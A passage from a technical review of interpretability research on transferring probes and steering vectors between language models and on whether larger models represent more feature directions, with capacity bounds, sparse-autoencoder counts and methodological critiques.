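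Directions can also transfer between models of very different sizes. *VERS* (2026) transfers a direction from Qwen3 1.7B to larger Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. The direction shortened the models' reasoning and reduced expressions of doubt at every size tested. The study also used maps to apply a tool that describes activations in words and rebuilds them from the description. The rebuilt activations kept 63% of the variance in the 1.7B model, but only 33–39% in two larger ones. A direction can therefore transfer well even between models where much of the activation does not.

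Average results can hide cases where a direction transfers poorly. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) takes vectors that change the language of a model's reply and transfers them from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. The transferred vectors worked nearly as well as the larger model's own for some languages but hardly worked for others.

### From Gemma to Llama

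Models from different companies usually have different vocabularies and training data, so transfer between them is a harder test. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) transferred labelled features from an SAE on Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.1 8B. Their "atlas" is this list of labelled features, unrelated to Javidnia's atlas of charts.

They ran 500,000 texts through both models and recorded the highest value each feature reached in each text. They then fitted a rotation from the Gemma features to the individual entries of Llama's feed-forward layers, and tried four other kinds of map.

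One test measured retrieval of 454 Llama entries with reliable descriptions. For each entry, the researchers generated 20 sentences that activate it, averaged the Gemma features on those sentences, and mapped the average to Llama. The score was 1 if the right entry ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The mean score was 0.97 with the rotation and 0.03 with ordinary linear regression.

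This test was probably easier than it sounds. The published random baseline of 0.0147 is what guessing among 454 candidates would give, so the ranking seems to have included only the selected entries, not all of the roughly 14,000 in the layer. The selection also favoured entries with clear meanings.

In a more demanding test on ordinary text, Puri and colleagues took 100 Gemma features and ranked 500,000 new texts by their Llama activations along the direction carried over from Gemma. They then checked whether texts containing the feature came near the top. The rotation did much better than chance but was far from exact, with an average precision of 0.39 to 0.49, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Regression scored 0.14 to 0.17, and random ranking scored 0.046.

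To test steering, they carried ten concepts to Llama and had a language model judge whether the generated text expressed them. If the share of such texts rises from r₀ to r, the score is

100 · (r − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

at the best of several strengths. A rise from 10% to 40% would score 33.

| Steered layer | Base Llama, carried | Base Llama, random | Instruction-tuned, carried | Instruction-tuned, random |
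|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.8 | 2.9 | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| 19 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 32.6 | 4.0 | 31.0 | 3.2 |
| All five | 31.4 | 1.9 | 41.8 | 2.7 |

The directions carried from one model to another had a large effect only when steering included layer 30, near the end of a 32-layer model. A direction added there can raise the probability of related words without much further processing. The results are therefore stronger evidence for shared links between concepts and words than for shared directions in the middle layers.

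### Carrying probes and steering vectors

The best recent evidence across model families distinguishes detecting a feature from controlling it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) studied truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, at layers about 44% of the way through each model.

They point out that the two kinds of direction need different maps. A steering vector is a change in the activation, so it goes forward through the map from A to B. A probe w computes a score from an activation. If the reverse map M predicts A's activations from B's, then

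w · h_A ≈ w · (Mh_B + b) = (Mᵀw) · h_B + constant

so the carried probe is Mᵀw. Suppose B has the same activations as A, except with the second entry doubled. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 2). The probe (1, 1), which adds the two entries, becomes (1, 0.5), because B's second entry is already twice as large. With a rotation, both rules give the same answer.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted the maps on neutral text, without labels for either concept, and measured how much of the target model's own performance a direction kept when carried over from another model. For probes, they subtracted the chance level of 0.5 from each AUROC before comparing them. If the target's own probe scores 0.90 and the carried probe scores 0.84, the carried probe keeps 0.34/0.40, or 85%, of the above-chance performance.

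The carried probes kept 81–91% of the performance above chance. Steering vectors kept a smaller share than probes in 11 of the 12 comparisons, which covered both concepts and every ordered pair of models. Individual comparisons were less certain. Under criteria set in advance, only three could be clearly classified and nine were inconclusive.

The probe result is good evidence that information about truth and sentiment is available in corresponding directions in all three models, but it doesn't show that the models use this information in the same way. If B's activations predict A's well, almost any property that a probe can read in A will also be readable in B. Steering tests whether a direction influences the output, and it usually gave weaker agreement.

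### What does a successful map prove?

A flexible linear map can fit unrelated data perfectly, so researchers need to test it on features they did not use to fit it. In three dimensions, for example, some linear map would match "violin", "tense" and "Paris" with almost any three random directions, and researchers would need a fourth feature to detect the problem.

Passing this test does not rule out other explanations. Suppose a map multiplies the first entry of every vector by 10 and the second by 0.1. It maps (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) and (1, −1) to (10, −0.1). These directions are at right angles in the source but have a cosine similarity of 0.9998 in the target. If the first axis of the target strongly affects sentiment, both will seem to be sentiment directions. Researchers therefore need to compare the result with random and unrelated directions sent through the same map, not only with random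 directions drawn in the target.

An offset can cause a similar problem. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) maps a steering vector v to Av + p, where p is the fitted map's constant offset. This adds the same vector p to every mapped direction, including random ones. The offset cancels when one mapped activation is subtracted from another, so a steering vector should be mapped without it.

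The main controls address different explanations:

| Control | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Use features that played no part in the fit | The map has memorised its training pairs |
| Fit the same kind of map on shuffled pairs | Any such map would produce the effect |
| Carry random and unrelated directions | The map sends most directions to a few influential ones |
| Allow only a rotation | The agreement depends on stretching the space |
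| Match the side effects on unrelated text | The carried direction disturbs the model more |

For the last control in their steering tests, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted each direction's strength so that all the directions changed the predictions on neutral text by the same amount. They also fitted rotations for comparison.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) combines several controls. It fits a rotation on directions for one set of words and tests it on words with different stems, so fitting on "violinist" can't help it place "violin". It compares the mapped direction with the target model's own direction, a random direction, and a direction mapped by a rotation fitted on shuffled pairs. It concludes that models agree approximately up to a rotation. Its language-model steering tests use directions for single words, so directions for broader features such as sentiment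 still need to be tested with the same controls.

Every method described here applies one map to a whole layer. If a feature's direction changes between charts, a single map could work in some contexts and fail in others. Fitting a separate map for each pair of matching charts would allow for this, but it would require many more adjustable numbers. Even a rotation of 32 axes has 496, so 90 pairs of charts would need more than 44,000. One could test these maps by fitting them on some charts of a semantic section, then using the second model's own transports to predict the section's direction in the remaining charts.

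## Do larger models have more meaning directions?

Larger models have room for more meaning directions, but it is still unclear whether they use more. Researchers need a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to count directions, and the tool's settings largely determine the count. They can measure the dimension of a model's representations without such a tool, but dimension is not a count of meanings.

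### One layer, three counts

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes three SAEs trained on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. An entry counts as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary entries | Dead | Entries in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

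The layer stayed the same, but the number of entries in use grew elevenfold. Better training might revive some of the dead entries, so they don't show that the largest SAE had found every feature.

One cause of such growth is feature splitting, in which one entry in a small dictionary becomes several narrower entries in a larger one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from earlier work. An entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

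Large dictionaries can also combine features. Suppose a model has directions for three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one, so the sparsity penalty favours it. The number of entries rises from six to nine, although the model still has six directions. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, it would rise from 200 to 10,000.

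Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions in a first SAE's dictionary. The second SAE split an entry for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Leask and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries contain new information. Using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for layer 8 of GPT-2, they added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked whether the smaller one then rebuilt activations more accurately. Entries unlike any in the smaller dictionary usually improved accuracy, while close matches usually reduced it because they represented the same thing twice. A larger dictionary therefore mixes new features with new descriptions of old ones, and they conclude that the choice of size is subjective.

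Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic that a fixed set of features exists. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, although a match required a cosine similarity of only 0.7, which allows two directions to be up to about 46 degrees apart.

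Features lost to splitting can also return in larger dictionaries. The best entry for the prefix "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed more active entries per text, so much of the splitting may come from limiting active entries too strictly.

According to Peng and colleagues' theory, SAEs learn the most common features first and rarer ones as their dictionaries grow. If so, the count would keep rising with dictionary size until it reached the true total, which might be far above 131,072. Their experiments cover only embeddings, so the results may differ for activations inside a language model.

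### Many entries for one curve

Curved features can also inflate the count, because an SAE may cover one curve with many entries. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that dozens of entries could each reduce the training loss slightly.

They then modelled how an SAE divides N entries between features. In the model, the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss from a feature with n entries falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it pays to keep adding entries to common curves, and

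features found ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

For α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as large finds only 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, a single common curve took up so many entries that a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

Real SAEs may avoid this problem because real features vary in strength, whereas the points on the circle were all equally far from its centre. When Michaud and colleagues varied that distance, extra entries stopped helping after about two per dimension, or four for a circle.

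They also tried to estimate α from two SAEs for Gemma by ranking entries by how often they were active. Frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, which they interpreted as an α between 0.5 and 0.7. But the slope in their formula is −(1 + α), so these values would make α negative. If the entries' frequencies reflect those of the features, a negative α points to the harmless case, in which the number of features keeps pace with the dictionary.

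Some inflation occurs in practice. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that five types of SAE used many more entries to rebuild a curve than the curve had dimensions. For calendar years, some entries were active every tenth year and tracked the last digit, while others tracked the decade.

### How many directions fit?

Mathematics can show how many directions a layer has room for. Suppose we want m directions in d dimensions, with no two having a cosine similarity above μ or below −μ. Garg and colleagues use a standard argument with random vectors whose entries are all 1/√d or −1/√d:

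1. The chance that a given pair breaks the limit is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2).
2. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of bad pairs is less than m²e^(−dμ²/2).
3. If this is at most 1, some choice of vectors has no bad pairs. That is true whenever

m ≤ e^(dμ²/4)

The table applies the formula to the widths of two real models.

| Largest cosine allowed | Gemma 2 2B (d = 2,304) | Llama 3.1 8B (d = 4,096) |
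|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 317 | 28,000 |
| 0.2 | 10 billion | 600 million billion |

These are guaranteed minimums. At 0.1, the formula gives fewer directions for Gemma than the 2,304 exactly perpendicular ones that fit. At 0.2, making the layer 1.8 times as wide multiplies the guaranteed minimum by about 60 million.

Even when directions fit in a model's activation space, it may be impossible to tell which ones are active if several are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If all three features are present in equal amounts, their vectors add up to zero, which is also the activation when none is present, so no method can recover the features from that activation.

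Linear probes need even more room. If at most k features are active, with amounts between −1 and 1, interference can add up to kμ. To keep the error below ε, we need μ = ε/k, and the formula then requires

d = 4k² ln(m) / ε²

The public SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 16,000 features, with 82 active at once. Guaranteeing an error below 0.25 for these numbers would take about 4 million dimensions, and Gemma has 2,304. The guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. With random directions, much of the interference would cancel, leaving a typical error of about √82/√2304, or 0.19. A layer of Gemma's width could therefore store this many features with fairly small errors on average, but without guaranteed accuracy for every combination.

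Garg and colleagues prove that no arrangement of directions can reduce the k² requirement by more than a factor of log k in the worst case. Capacity also depends on details of the readout. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) analyses layers that detect combinations of features and finds that changing one threshold can reduce capacity from m features to the fourth root of m, for instance from 100 million to 100.

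A model must also compute with its features, which takes more dimensions than storing them. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reviews explicit constructions in which a network of width d carries out logical operations on about d^1.5 features, or nearly d² if it cleans up the values after each step. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this is about 110,000 or 5.3 million features at Gemma's width. Doubling the width would multiply the first figure by about 2.8 and the second by 4, a much slower increase than under the exponential formula.

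### Does a model use the room it has?

Width does limit one total. For a feature with direction w, Shi and colleagues define its share of the dimensions as

C = ‖w‖⁴ / Σⱼ (w · wⱼ)²

where the sum covers all the features, including the feature itself. The shares can't add up to more than d. In the toy network with five features arranged in a pentagon, each has a share of 2/5, and the total is 2. A wider layer has more to share out, and it can either add features or give the existing ones larger shares.

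*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that a toy model below a critical width represents only some of its features, and widening it adds more. Above that width, the model represents all of them, so widening it further only reduces their overlap, and the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the width.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds the same inverse relationship in language models and concludes that they rely heavily on superposition. If so, larger models might have better separated directions rather than more of them. However, Shi and colleagues note that the fit to language models doesn't establish the mechanism. Also, the toy models have a fixed list of features, while a larger language model may learn features that a smaller one doesn't.

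### Dimensions within one family

The cleanest way to test the effect of size is to compare models that differ in little else. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) did this with seven Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same data. They gave every model the same sets of 10,000 artificial sentences, took the activation of the last token of each sentence, and averaged the results over all layers.

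They measured two kinds of dimension. Linear dimension is the number of PCA axes needed to explain 99% of the variance. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which activations vary locally, so a curved line has an intrinsic dimension of 1 no matter how many axes it bends through.

To estimate intrinsic dimension, they compared each activation's distances to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂. If activations are spread evenly over I dimensions at this scale, then

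P(r₂/r₁ ≤ μ) = 1 − μ^(−I)

and the average of log(r₂/r₁) is 1/I. The second neighbour is typically about 65% farther away than the first in two dimensions, but only 11% farther in ten.

Linear dimension grew in proportion to the models' width and was in the thousands for the larger ones. Intrinsic dimension stayed near 10, with no significant trend. The results were similar for ordinary text.

Neither intrinsic dimension nor linear dimension counts meaning directions. Suppose every text contains exactly one of 2,000 features, at varying strength. The activations lie on 2,000 separate lines, so the intrinsic dimension is 1, while the linear dimension could be as high as 2,000. Doubling the number of features would leave the intrinsic dimension at 1. Linear dimension can't exceed the width of the layer, so it can't count features in superposition.

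Lee and colleagues also found that linear dimension tracked the variety of word combinations, even after they shuffled the words in sentences into nonsense. The growth of linear dimension with model width is therefore poor evidence that larger models represent more meanings.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found no clear link between intrinsic dimension and model size, but *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) found that intrinsic dimension tended to rise with size.

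| Study | Models | Largest | Held fixed | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Seven Pythia models | 12 billion parameters | Training data, test texts, last token, average over layers | About 10 |
| *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* | Two sizes from each of three families | Width 2,048 | Estimator, highest value of any layer | 19 to 22 |
| *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* | Several families | Width 4,096 | Sets of multiple-choice questions | 5 to 38 |
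| *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* | Six Qwen3 models | 32 billion parameters | Family, base versions, estimator | Tends to rise |

The Qwen3 models also differ in the length of text they can process and in whether they use the same vectors for input and output tokens, so size may not be the cause of the rise. That study also used a different estimator. Estimates depend on the number of neighbours too, because close neighbours describe a smaller scale than distant ones. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) therefore uses six neighbourhood scales, from 16 to 512 neighbours.

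### Dictionaries for several sizes

SAE designers choose the number of dictionary entries, so even when SAEs are trained on several sizes of one model family, that number is not a direct count of each model's meaning directions. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) makes most of its dictionaries 16 times as wide as the model's activations. This gives about 32,000 entries for Qwen3 1.7B, 64,000 for Qwen3 8B and 80,000 for Qwen3.5 27B, the largest model in the collection with a standard design.

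The collection also covers Qwen3 30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Its activations are still no wider than those of the 1.7B model. One of its dictionaries has 32,000 entries, the same as the 1.7B model's, and another has 128,000.

The SAEs for Llama and Gemma, which come from different developers, also differ in their training text and in how they limit the number of active entries (*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends treating findings from such varied settings as reference points instead of established rules.

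The best attempt at a count is *ScopeSAE* (2026). For each token, its SAE selects the layer, from the middle half of the model's layers, that matters most for the next prediction. The paper used the same 100 million tokens of web text for every model. It counted an SAE entry as an interpretable feature if the entry was active strongly enough and in enough contexts.

| Model | Dictionary entries | Active per token | Counted as interpretable | Share of dictionary |
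|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7,168 | 32 | 433 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28,672 | 128 | 13,229 | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16,384 | 64 | 5,319 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,768 | 128 | 14,022 | 43% |

The paper concludes that larger models contain more separable features. For Llama, most of the increase could come from the larger dictionary, which doubled in size while the feature count rose 2.6 times. For Qwen, the dictionary grew fourfold and the feature count rose 31 times, which dictionary size alone doesn't easily explain. But the limit on active entries also rose fourfold, and the paper omits the obvious control of using the larger settings on the smaller model.

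The method also affects the count. On Llama 3.2 1B, ordinary SAEs trained on one layer at a time found between 2,675 and 3,135 interpretable features, compared with 5,319 for ScopeSAE. Three runs with different seeds varied by only about 50 features, but this repeatability doesn't show that the count reflects the model more than the method.

Model size may affect the kinds of dictionary entries as well as their number. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), the share of entries tied to a single token fell to about a third of its previous value with each tenfold increase in parameters, though only three models were tested. In GPT-2 Small, making the dictionary eight times as large raised the share from 0.8% to 1.48%. If larger models also get larger dictionaries, the two effects partly cancel.

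For a better comparison, researchers could train dictionaries with the same range of sizes on every model in a family, using several seeds, the same text and the same relative depth. They could then count the directions that recur across seeds and sizes, treating entries that cover one curve as a single feature. If larger models had more recurring directions at every dictionary size, that would be good evidence that they represent more features. The existing counts of semantic sections can't replace this test because they cover only one model per family.

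### Models without attention

Mamba is a state space model, which carries forward a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead of using attention to look back at it. *Towards Universality* (2024) compares SAE features from a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and a Pythia model with 160 million. The Mamba model has 24 layers and the Pythia model has 12, so any layer-by-layer comparison has to match layers by relative depth.

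*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) compared the same size of Mamba with Pythia 70M on 10 million tokens and found no systematic difference between the models. On a measure of overlap between features, 99.98% of Mamba's features scored near the top of the range. But when almost every feature scores highly, the measure can't separate good matches from poor ones unless shuffled data score much lower.

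Nagaraj did report one difference. Pythia had separate features for different kinds of unusual formatting, while Mamba combined unrelated cases in "junk drawer" features. Nagaraj attributes this to Mamba's fixed-size summary. If that explanation is right, Mamba models with a larger summary should combine fewer of these cases. Testing this would require SAEs with several seeds for each model.
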